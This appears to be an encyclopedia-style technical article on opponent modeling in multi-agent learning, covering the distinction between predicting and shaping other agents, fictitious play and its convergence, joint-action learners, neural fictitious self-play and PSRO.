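# Opponent modeling that predicts other agents without planning to influence them

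## The difference between predicting other agents and steering them

In artificial intelligence and game theory, opponent modeling means estimating how another agent behaves in order to respond well to it. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers still use it for any other agent in an interaction, including partners. Their survey defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play.

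An agent that only predicts others takes their forecast behaviour as given and chooses its best response, without counting its own effect on their future policies. An agent that steers others also works out how its conduct will change them, and acts partly to bring about that change. Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent steers others through their learning. The distinction between predicting and steering is easy to define mathematically but much harder to apply to some real systems.

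### Two small games

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A best response is the action or policy that gives an agent the most reward, given what it expects the others to do. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

In the prisoner's dilemma two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the rewards that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used, with the row agent's reward first in each cell:

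| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other agent does (0 against −1, or −2 against −3). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both agents would score higher, at −1 each, if both cooperated. Predicting the other agent's move doesn't help here, because defecting is the best response to either move.

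Predicting the opponent helps a great deal in matching pennies. Each agent shows heads or tails, and the matching agent wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability p, the matching agent expects 2p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails, so heads is the best response when p is above one half and tails when it is below. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability. A small forecasting error near one half can change the best response from always heads to always tails, as when the forecast is 0.49 instead of 0.51.

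When the same agents play either game for many rounds, their policies can depend on what has happened so far. Foerster and colleagues studied policies that remember one round. Five probabilities fully describe such a policy, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known example, cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last action. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round, while two permanent defectors average −2. In the infinitely repeated game, both pairs are Nash equilibria if later rounds carry enough weight.

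### The parts of a predictor

A predictor records other agents' behaviour, fits a model to that record, and responds to the model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the record up to time t as a history hₜ, the fitted model as m(hₜ), and the agent's action as a draw from its best response to m(hₜ). *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes the same process as a loop common in game theory, in which the agent starts with some model of the opponent, plays the best response to it, observes what the opponent does, revises the model, and repeats.

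In matching pennies, the record is a list of the opponent's past choices, and the simplest model is the share of heads in it. If the opponent has shown heads 70% of the time, the model is p = 0.7, so the agent plays heads and expects to win 0.4 points a round. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that this kind of counting is enough in simple repeated games against an opponent that never changes its policy. It fails when information is hidden. In a card game, the record may lack the opponent's hand, so the agent cannot tell which decision the opponent was facing and therefore which count to update.

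An agent's model of its opponent also limits what the agent can plan for. *Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling) classifies learning agents by how much history they remember and how much history they assume their opponents use. An agent may remember everything and still assume that its opponent has no memory. It is then rational for the agent to estimate one fixed mixture of the opponent's actions and play the best response to it, so it does not use most of what it remembers.

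All of this assumes that the modeled policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. A stationary policy can still produce varied behaviour. Tit-for-tat, for example, switches between cooperating and defecting while following the same rule. (Some authors, including Chang and Kaelbling, use the word only for policies without memory.) Early modeling methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the extra work of tracking changes, according to Albrecht and Stone, and more of the later ones allow for some adaptation.

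An agent can allow for changes in its opponents' behavior and still only predict them, without planning to influence them. Mailath (1998), writing about evolutionary game theory in economics, called players naive in two senses: they do not see that their own behavior may affect their opponents' future play, and they typically ignore the possibility that their opponents are adjusting too. An agent can correct the second problem without correcting the first. If it refits its model every round, it will roughly track a changing opponent, but its plans will still ignore how its own actions contributed to those changes.

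### The dividing test

Suppose that each policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters: θ₁ for the agent in question and θ₂ for its opponent. They might be the five probabilities above or the weights of a neural network. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the total reward that agent 1 expects when the two policies meet, with a reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Then:

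- a predictor chooses θ₁ to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as a constant;
- a shaper chooses θ₁ to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)).

Δθ₂ is the change the opponent will make to its parameters at its next update. It depends on θ₁ because the opponent learns from playing against θ₁. Foerster and colleagues built their shaping method, LOLA, on this objective. They assumed that the opponent takes a single step in the direction that most quickly raises its own expected reward V₂, so Δθ₂ = η∇V₂, where η is the step size and ∇V₂ is the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂.

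Matching pennies illustrates the difference. If the matching agent shows heads with probability x and its opponent does so with probability y, the matching agent's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1) a round. When y is 0.6, a predictor sets x to 1, always showing heads, and expects to win 0.2 a round. But an opponent that learns with a step size of 0.1 then lowers y by 2 × 0.1 × (2x − 1), which is 0.2. The opponent now shows heads 40% of the time, so always showing heads loses an average of 0.2 a round. The predictor can refit its model and switch to tails, but only after it has started losing.

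A shaper accounts for the opponent's shift before choosing. It maximises (2x − 1)(2y − 1) − 0.4(2x − 1)², which peaks at x = 0.625. The opponent then drifts only to 0.55, and the shaper still expects to win 0.025 a round after the update. Foerster and colleagues explain LOLA agents' behaviour in this game in much the same way. Exploiting an opponent's departure from equilibrium brings an immediate gain but exposes the exploiter to the opponent's next learning step.

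An agent is a shaper if, when choosing θ₁, it treats the opponent's update Δθ₂ as depending on that choice. An agent that forecasts Δθ₂ but treats the forecast as a fixed number and best-responds to the result is not a shaper. An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser works this way.

Later methods look further ahead than one update. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), a shaper plays a series of episodes, each a complete run of a game, against an opponent that updates its policy after every episode. The shaper updates its own parameters only after the series ends, to maximise its total reward across all the episodes. It doesn't need a formula for how the opponent learns, because that learning affects the shaper's rewards in later episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the same arrangement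 to small language models. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game, and the shaper updated after every five games.

### Influence on moves and influence on learning

In these set-ups, an agent can affect its opponent in two ways. Within an episode, its actions can change the opponent's next moves but not the opponent's policy. Between episodes, the policy itself can change as the opponent learns from the agent's past actions. Khan and colleagues distinguish the information that each kind of influence requires. "History" is the record of the current episode, which a policy like tit-for-tat needs to reward or punish the opponent. "Context" is the record across episodes, which shows how the opponent's policy is changing.

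Influence on moves is open to a predictor as well. Consider an agent that has correctly modeled its opponent as a tit-for-tat player, in a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round and γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used. It has three plans worth comparing:

- Cooperating throughout earns −1 a round, a discounted total of −25.
- Defecting throughout earns 0 once and −2 ever after, a total of −48.
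- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 0 and −3 by turns, a total of about −37.

Cooperation yields the higher return, and the same arithmetic makes it the best plan whenever γ is above one half. The agent cooperates because defecting now would make the opponent defect next. In everyday terms that is steering, and the predictor's formula covers it because the opponent's habit of retaliating is part of θ₂, so V₁ already includes its consequences. The formula leaves out any change in that habit.

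A myopic agent plans neither kind of influence. It forecasts the opponent's next action and chooses the action with the highest payoff in that round. Against tit-for-tat, it defects every round even if all its forecasts are correct, for a total of −48. Better prediction would not help, because the agent ignores how its action affects later rounds.

The division by episodes works well as long as learning happens only between them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that also learn within episodes. The agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole episode so far before each action, and they played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn five-probability policy, without being told which. A version trained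 only against the random policies learned to identify its opponent's policy and move to a best response before the episode ended, without any change to its parameters. Such an agent has a fixed policy in the formal sense, but it learns during the episode, where its opponent can observe the change. An opponent that plans a best response to the fixed network therefore also plans its effect on that learning. Weis and colleagues describe the agents trained against both kinds of opponent as naive learners on the fast timescale of the episode and learning-aware ones on the slow timescale of training. Calling such an agent a predictor is therefore unclear unless the timescale is specified.

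### Prediction without an explicit model

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In the notation above, it repeatedly moves θ₁ a small step in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), holding θ₂ at its current value. Shoham and colleagues call this model-free learning, in which the agent learns over time how well its own actions do without estimating the opponent's policy.

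A naive learner is the limiting case of a predictor. It has the same objective but implicitly assumes that the other agents will keep behaving as they do now. If its opponent is a fixed tit-for-tat player, a naive learner can discover that cooperation earns more reward, because the opponent's retaliation affects its rewards. When two naive learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither has a fixed opponent to learn from, and Foerster and colleagues found that from random starting policies they very probably end in mutual defection.

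A designer might still want an agent that predicts without steering, because a shaper can push others into behaviour that benefits the shaper at their expense. Garcia Segura and colleagues raise this danger for language-model agents, along with the hope that shaping could foster cooperation. The predictor's objective does not reward changing how others learn, but that may not be enough to stop an agent from changing them.

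## Fictitious play, which responds to the record of past actions

Fictitious play is one of the earliest methods for predicting an opponent's actions. George W. Brown described it in an unpublished RAND Corporation report in 1949 and in print in 1951. He wanted a way to solve two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In his procedure, two imaginary players play the game repeatedly, each responding to the other's past actions, and their long-run behaviour gives the solution. Economists later adopted the procedure as a model of how players learn.

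### Count, forecast, respond

In every round each player does three things:

1. It counts how often the opponent has taken each action so far.
2. It divides each count by the total and treats the results as the probabilities of the opponent's next action.
3. It plays a best response to those probabilities, looking only at the coming round.

Brown's players have no past actions to count before the first round, so they open with an arbitrary action. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) instead gives each player initial weights, which are added to the counts as if they were earlier observations. If the weight on action a is wₐ, the weights add up to W, and the opponent has taken action a nₐ times in t rounds, the forecast probability of a is (wₐ + nₐ)/(W + t).

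Take matching pennies again. Suppose the matching player opens with weights of 1.5 on heads and 1 on tails, and its opponent, which wins when the coins differ, opens with 1 and 1.5. The half-points prevent ties. The first eight rounds go like this, with each player's counts as they stand before the round:

| Round | Matching player's counts (heads, tails) | Matching player shows | Opponent's counts (heads, tails) | Opponent shows | Winner |
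|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1 | heads | 1, 1.5 | heads | matching player |
| 2 | 2.5, 1 | heads | 2, 1.5 | tails | opponent |
| 3 | 2.5, 2 | heads | 3, 1.5 | tails | opponent |
| 4 | 2.5, 3 | tails | 4, 1.5 | tails | matching player |
| 5 | 2.5, 4 | tails | 4, 2.5 | tails | matching player |
| 6 | 2.5, 5 | tails | 4, 3.5 | tails | matching player |
| 7 | 2.5, 6 | tails | 4, 4.5 | heads | opponent |
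| 8 | 3.5, 6 | tails | 4, 5.5 | heads | opponent |

In round 4, for example, the matching player forecasts heads with probability 2.5/5.5, or about 0.45, and so switches to tails.

The pairs of choices come in runs. Heads against heads lasts one round, heads against tails two, tails against tails three, and tails against heads four (rounds 7 to 10). Each later run is one round longer than the last. The loser of a run repeats the losing choice until its counts favor the other one, so in the hundredth run one player loses a hundred times in a row.

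The frequencies still approach the equilibrium of one half each. After k runs the players have played about k²/2 rounds, while a player's heads and tails differ by at most about k. The share of heads is therefore within roughly 1/k of one half, or 1/√(2t) after t rounds. This margin is about one percentage point after 5,000 rounds, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

### The belief behind the counting

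Fudenberg and Kreps point out that counting is exactly what a Bayesian player would do under two conditions. The player must believe that its opponent draws every action from the same unknown probabilities, independently of past play. Its uncertainty about those probabilities must also follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for beliefs about unknown proportions.

Suppose the opponent has two actions, heads and tails, and plays heads with fixed probability p. Let the player's initial belief give each value of p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, each observed heads multiplies that weight by p, and each observed tails multiplies it by 1 − p. After h heads and s tails, the exponents are a + h − 1 and b + s − 1, and the average value of p is (a + h)/(a + b + h + s). This is the counting formula with a and b as the initial weights. Expected payoffs in a single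 round depend on p only through its average, so that average is all the player needs to know about p to find its best response.

The belief that the opponent acts with fixed probabilities also justifies looking only one round ahead, because nothing the player does can change those probabilities. When both players use fictitious play, each is wrong about the other, because each chooses actions in response to the other's past actions.

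The order of past actions therefore makes no difference to the forecast. Six tails followed by six heads produce the same forecast as twelve rounds that alternate between the two, even though a person watching would probably expect another heads in the first case. Forecasts also change more slowly as the rounds accumulate. If the opening weights are negligible, a new observation after t rounds counts for only 1/(t + 1) of the next forecast.

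### Where play settles

A Nash equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by switching alone. Once two fictitious players play a strict equilibrium, they repeat it in every later round. Each player's action was a best response to its old forecast, and it is the only best response to the action the opponent just took. The new forecast is a weighted average of the old forecast and the opponent's latest action, and each action's expected payoff is averaged with the same weights, so the player's current action is now its only best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players reach the strict equilibrium in the first round because defecting is always the best response.

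Play can also approach an equilibrium without settling on one action, as it does in matching pennies. Fudenberg and Kreps show that if both players' frequencies converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. An action that is not a best response to the limiting frequencies eventually stops being a best response to the forecasts. The player then stops playing it, and its share of the record falls toward zero.

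Whether the frequencies converge at all depends on the game. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists the main classes in which they do:

- zero-sum games, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951;
- identical-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff;
- potential games, in which a single shared score rises or falls in proportion to a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches;
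- nondegenerate 2-by-n games, in which one player has two actions, the other has any number, and the payoffs contain no troublesome ties.

The condition about ties is necessary. In 1961 Koichi Miyasawa proved convergence for all 2-by-2 games, but the proof relied on a particular rule for choosing between equally good actions. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Aner Sela found a 2-by-2 game in which a different rule prevents convergence.

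The order in which players update also matters. In the matching pennies table, both players update simultaneously, as in nearly all modern work. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns, so the second player adds the first player's latest action to its counts before choosing.

Convergence in potential games is much easier to prove when players take turns. When a player switches, its old action was best against the old record, and its new action is best against the record with one more observation. Only that observation can have caused the switch, so the new action must do at least as well as the old one against the opponent's latest action. If there are no payoff ties, every switch therefore raises the shared score, which cannot rise for ever in a finite game, so switching has to stop. The argument fails with simultaneous updates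 because both players may switch at once, each improving its payoff against an action the other has just abandoned. Berger's proof covers a wider class than the list above because the shared score only has to move in the same direction as the switching player's payoff.

### How fast the frequencies converge

In zero-sum games, researchers measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. This is the most the first player could earn against the second player's action frequencies, minus what the first player's own frequencies would earn if the second player responded optimally. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

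Robinson's proof uses induction, removing one action from the game at a time. When the players have m and n actions, it implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant factor. For two actions each, the exponent is −1/2, as in the matching pennies example. For ten actions each, it is −1/18, and halving the gap at that rate would take about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, which would mean that halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

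The conjecture stood for 55 years until Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted it for the case in which players may break ties however they like. Their game extends matching pennies to n actions, with the first player scoring a point when both choose the same one. They found a way of playing it that closes the gap only at the rate t^(−1/n). The count for one action gets ahead, and the players then spend a long stretch on the other n − 1, as if playing the smaller game, until the counts level out and the pattern can repeat. But at each stage the players have to pick the right action from several equally good ones, and no fixed tie-breaking rule would produce those picks.

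Fictitious play converges quickly in the same game under an ordinary tie-breaking rule. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) studied games in which the players score only when they choose the same action, though the payoff may differ between actions. They showed that Karlin's rate holds if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. As with the runs in matching pennies, the proof relies on total imbalance growing by at most a constant in each phase of play, while the phases get longer in proportion to that imbalance.

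That left open whether Karlin was right about games without ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that he was not, using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first move and converges at a rate of only t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that a long spell in one copy undoes progress in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first move. With 20 actions, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 116 actions it takes 1,024 times as many. No single power of t therefore bounds the rate for all zero-sum games, although nobody yet knows how slow a game of a given size can be under a fixed tie-breaking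 rule.

The gap can be small even when the players have not found the equilibrium actions. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) gives a three-action zero-sum game in which the second action beats the first by 1 and the third beats both by 2⁻ᵏ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the third action. If they open with the first, they move to the second and stay there until 2ᵏ rounds have passed, which is more than a million when k is 20. Each player gives up only 2⁻ᵏ a round during that time, so its payoffs are nearly optimal even though it is not choosing the equilibrium action. The equilibrium is therefore a poor predictor of what the players do in these rounds.

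Moon's result concerns games with many equilibria, where convergence to the set of equilibria still leaves open which one the players reach. In one example the first player chooses between two rows and the second among three columns, and the entries are what the second pays the first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium the second player always chooses column 3, and the first may play row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the first player's frequencies lie inside that range, the second player keeps choosing column 3. Both rows give the same payoff against that column, so the first player has no reason to switch and repeats the same row until its frequencies leave the range. The second player then moves to a column against which the overused row does worse than the other, the first player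 eventually switches, and the frequencies drift back across the range to the other side. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds they kept swinging between the two ends. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can stop this in any game where neither player has a strictly dominated action and one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size and all use every action, provided that player's frequencies start outside the region.

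### Shapley's game, where the frequencies never settle

Outside these classes, the frequencies may not converge. The standard example is a 3-by-3 game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes as a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors. In a simple version, both players choose A, B or C. The first player scores a point if their choices match. The second scores a point if its choice comes right after the first player's in the cycle A, B, C, A. Otherwise neither scores. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

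Under fictitious play the first player copies whichever action the second has used most, and the second plays the one after whichever action the first has used most. If both open with A and stick with their current action when there is a tie, play proceeds in these runs:

| Rounds | First player | Second player | Length of run | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | first |
| 2–3 | A | B | 2 | second |
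| 4–7 | B | B | 4 | first |
| 8–14 | B | C | 7 | second |
| 15–26 | C | C | 12 | first |
| 27–45 | C | A | 19 | second |
| 46–74 | A | A | 29 | first |
| 75–118 | A | B | 44 | second |

Runs grow faster in Shapley's game than in a zero-sum game. Wang notes that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, so any one run becomes a negligible part of the record. In Shapley's game each run ends up about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up about a third of the record, which is enough to keep the frequencies shifting. The first player's share of A is 7% after 45 rounds, 64% after 118 and 27% after 282.

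More data does not help these players, because each new run outweighs much of what came before it. They still earn more than they would in equilibrium. One of them scores in every round, so together they earn one point a round, compared with an average of two-thirds of a point in equilibrium. According to Brandt and colleagues, Shapley remarked that fictitious play fails in this way only in games that combine coordination and competition. That fits the convergence results, since zero-sum games are purely competitive and identical-interest games are purely cooperative.

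### Frequencies that settle while the players miscoordinate

Convergence can be misleading too. Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate this with a version of the battle of the sexes, in which each of two players either insists on its own preference or gives way. If only one insists, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. A player does better by insisting as long as its opponent insists less than two-thirds of the time, and in the mixed equilibrium each player insists with probability two-thirds.

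If the two players start with identical weights, in a ratio that rules out ties, they make the same forecasts and take the same actions, so their records stay identical. After the first few rounds, both repeatedly insist twice and then give way. The frequencies of insisting and giving way converge to two-thirds and one-third, which is the Nash equilibrium. Because their actions always match, both players get zero every round, although their forecasts lead them to expect about two-thirds of a point.

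Both forecasts have the right long-run frequencies, but they leave out that the opponent insists in exactly the rounds when the player does. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern. They also admit that the example is fragile, since for almost all payoffs in a 2-by-2 game the players' actions become uncorrelated in the long run. They suspect that more robust examples exist in larger games but could not prove it. If the players took turns, as in Brown's original version, the symmetry would break, and Berger's theorem implies that they would then settle on one of the two outcomes in which one player gives way.

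Fudenberg and Kreps take the example to show that frequencies are the wrong thing to measure. They propose a stricter test, under which the probabilities with which players choose their actions in each round must converge. Two players who both insist in one round and both give way in the next fail this test, even if their average play matches the equilibrium.

### The defence from large populations

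Ignoring their influence on each other's forecasts can lower fictitious players' payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game in which a player who always takes the best immediate action ends up with 2 per round, but could get 3 by sticking to an action that is worse at first until the opponent adapted. They therefore felt obliged to explain why players would be so short-sighted.

Fudenberg and Kreps consider two simple excuses for ignoring one's influence on opponents' future play, and find neither convincing. A player might care very little about the future, but learning requires frequent play, and only an extremely impatient player would ignore rounds that come so soon. A player might also believe that its opponents follow fixed policies, but Fudenberg and Kreps ask "why should a player imagine that his rivals are so different from himself?"

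Their better answer is to change the setting. Imagine 5,000 people in each role of the game, matched at random, who do not know how their current opponents have acted before. They describe three versions:

- One group plays at a time and everyone sees the result. Each person plays so rarely that the next occasion is too distant to matter much.
- Everyone plays in every round and learns only the overall percentages. One person among 5,000 can shift those by at most 0.02 percentage points.
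- Everyone plays in every round and remembers only their own encounters. A person can influence today's opponent but will probably not meet that opponent again soon.

In all three cases, ignoring one's influence seems sensible because that influence is so small. This defence doesn't extend to a pair of agents that meet repeatedly, as in every game described so far. Even for large populations, Fudenberg and Kreps offered it as a plausible intuition and left open whether it had a firm basis.

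Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, tested the third version by adding a single rational, far-sighted player to a large population of fictitious players. Contrary to the intuition, Ellison found that this player sometimes has a reason to behave differently from the others, because behaviour can spread by contagion. An opponent who changes its behaviour after meeting the rational player affects its own later opponents, and they affect theirs.

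Suppose two people earn 9 points each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. A player does best to choose X whenever they forecast more than a one-tenth chance that the other will choose X. In a population where everyone plays Y, a person who has had five encounters will switch to X after meeting a single X-player, because X now makes up a sixth of the record. The far-sighted player gives up 1 point by playing X today and may start a chain of switches that leads to many rounds earning 9. Long memories slow the chain down, because someone with a hundred recorded encounters with Y would have to meet X-players twelve times before switching.

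Contagion also works better towards X than towards Y, because people would switch from X back to Y only if Y filled more than nine-tenths of their records. Ellison found that in 2-by-2 games the process favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action has the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. A large population therefore makes it safer to ignore one's influence, but how safe depends on the payoffs and on how easily one person's switch sets off another's.

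## Learning a best response to a modelled opponent

A fictitious player needs a forecast of its opponent's action and a table of what each pair of actions pays. Often nobody can supply the table, because the agents don't know the payoffs or because the game has too many situations to list. Reinforcement learning lets an agent estimate payoffs from its own experience instead. In the simplest form of Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action a. After taking a and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

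Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. In a game with several decisions, the estimate becomes Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and chooses its best actions from then on.

### Learned values for pairs of actions

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, joined Q-learning to the counting of fictitious play. They studied repeated games in which all agents receive the same reward. Their joint-action learner keeps an estimate Q(a, b) for each combination of its own action a and its partner's action b, and it also counts the partner's past actions. If Pr(b) is the share of b in those counts, the learner values its own action a at

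EV(a) = Σ_b Pr(b) Q(a, b)

They compared it with an independent learner, a naive learner that ignores the partner's actions and keeps only Q(a). Both kinds explored at random at first, then increasingly favoured the actions with the highest estimated values.

The first test was a game with two actions each, in which the agents earned 10 if they chose matching actions and nothing otherwise. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, the joint-action learners coordinated slightly more reliably than the independent learners. An independent learner's Q(a) is an average over whatever its partner did while the learner was playing a. The joint-action learner computes nearly the same average from its counts and uses it in the same way.

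A second game has a penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Play 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

Suppose k is −100 and the partner is still choosing at random. Actions 1 and 3 then average −30, while action 2 averages about 0.67. Both agents drift to action 2, which confirms each agent's prediction that the other will play it, and they keep earning 2 a round when they could earn 10. A joint-action learner may have accurate estimates of the payoffs of 10 but not act on them, because it predicts that its partner is unlikely to play 1 or 3.

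Claus and Boutilier noted that an agent could escape by steering its partner, deliberately repeating action 3 until the partner's counts shifted, but that planning this properly can be intractable. They instead tried a simpler rule that mixes EV(a) with the most that a could earn if the partner matched it. In preliminary experiments with k at −10, pairs of agents using this rule reached a 10-point equilibrium. Each agent's optimistic choices moved its partner's forecasts in a useful direction, although neither agent represented that effect.

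As in fictitious play, a long record of past play made the joint-action learners slow to change their best responses. Claus and Boutilier reported that counting only recent rounds looked promising in early trials.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Even a table of learned values soon becomes too large. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that every additional agent enlarges the space of situations and actions. A neural network can replace the table. It takes a description of the situation and returns a value for each action, so experience in one situation informs the estimates for similar ones. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN).

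Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used such networks to apply fictitious play to poker, where players make several decisions and cannot see each other's cards. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent has two networks, each with its own memory.

The best-response network estimates Q(s, a), where s includes the cards the agent has seen and the betting so far. Its memory holds recent experience of play against the other agents, stored as a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation s′. Training reduces the average of

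(r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where an older copy of the network supplies the value for s′.

The average-policy network returns a probability for each action and learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. Its memory holds situations and actions from episodes in which the agent followed its best-response network. The training loss is −log Π(s, a), where Π(s, a) is the probability the network gives to the action a taken in situation s. The agent fills this memory by reservoir sampling, which keeps a random selection of everything seen so far, so that the memory represents the whole of training. In the smaller of the two poker games that Heinrich and Silver tested, this memory held 2 million entries and the best-response network's memory held 200,000.

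Before each episode, the agent chooses its best-response network with probability η (the mixing parameter) and its average-policy network otherwise. This probability has to be above 0 so that the agent produces best-response behaviour for the average-policy network to imitate. If it were 1, all agents would always play their newest policies, and the training data would shift sharply as those policies changed. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1. The other agents then face mostly average behaviour with a small share of the latest best response, so they learn to respond to the policy the average is moving towards.

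Neither network models the opponent. Each agent learns its own average policy and plays it most of the time, so the other agents' experience contains roughly the average that fictitious play would have estimated by counting past actions. This depends on every agent running the same procedure. The method trains a policy for later use, and an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent could not rely on that opponent to play its own average policy.

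The main test was Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The measure was exploitability, the average amount that a best-responding opponent could win, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver reduced exploitability to 0.06, a level that an exact version of fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 passes through the whole game. The current policies of DQN agents were highly exploitable, and the average of their policies did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver's method diverged when the average-policy memory kept only recent play, and it stalled when η was 0.5.

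In Limit Texas Hold'em, the trained agent lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 13.6 to 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. These were narrow defeats for an agent that started with no poker strategy, since a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

### Best responses to a growing set of policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the payoff table back in a smaller form, with whole policies in place of single actions. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, runs as follows:

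1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record their average rewards in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture, which gives each player's policies their probabilities.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mixture. Add it to the set and go back to step 2.

The opponents in step 4 do not change while the new policy is learning, so any single-agent learning method will do.

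Several older algorithms differ only in how they choose the mixture. Equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, and a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, if double oracle starts with only rock, it first adds paper, the best response to rock. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy does better against that mixture, so the procedure stops.

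An agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture may be unprepared for opponents outside it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the set at least a small probability. The table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each, so they also developed a parallel version, called deep cognitive hierarchies, that trains a fixed number of levels at once and stores no table.

In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. Both versions of PSRO earned more against a set of fixed programs. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their agents had learned to recognise weak play and adjust to it during a hand, which left them somewhat further from equilibrium.

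### Choosing from a list of candidate opponents

An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent may have only a few rounds to adapt. Type-based reasoning speeds up adaptation by assuming that the opponent follows one of several known policies, called types. A domain expert can write the types, or the agent can reuse models of opponents it has met before. The agent starts with a probability for each type, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action it observes, and plans against the resulting mixture of types.

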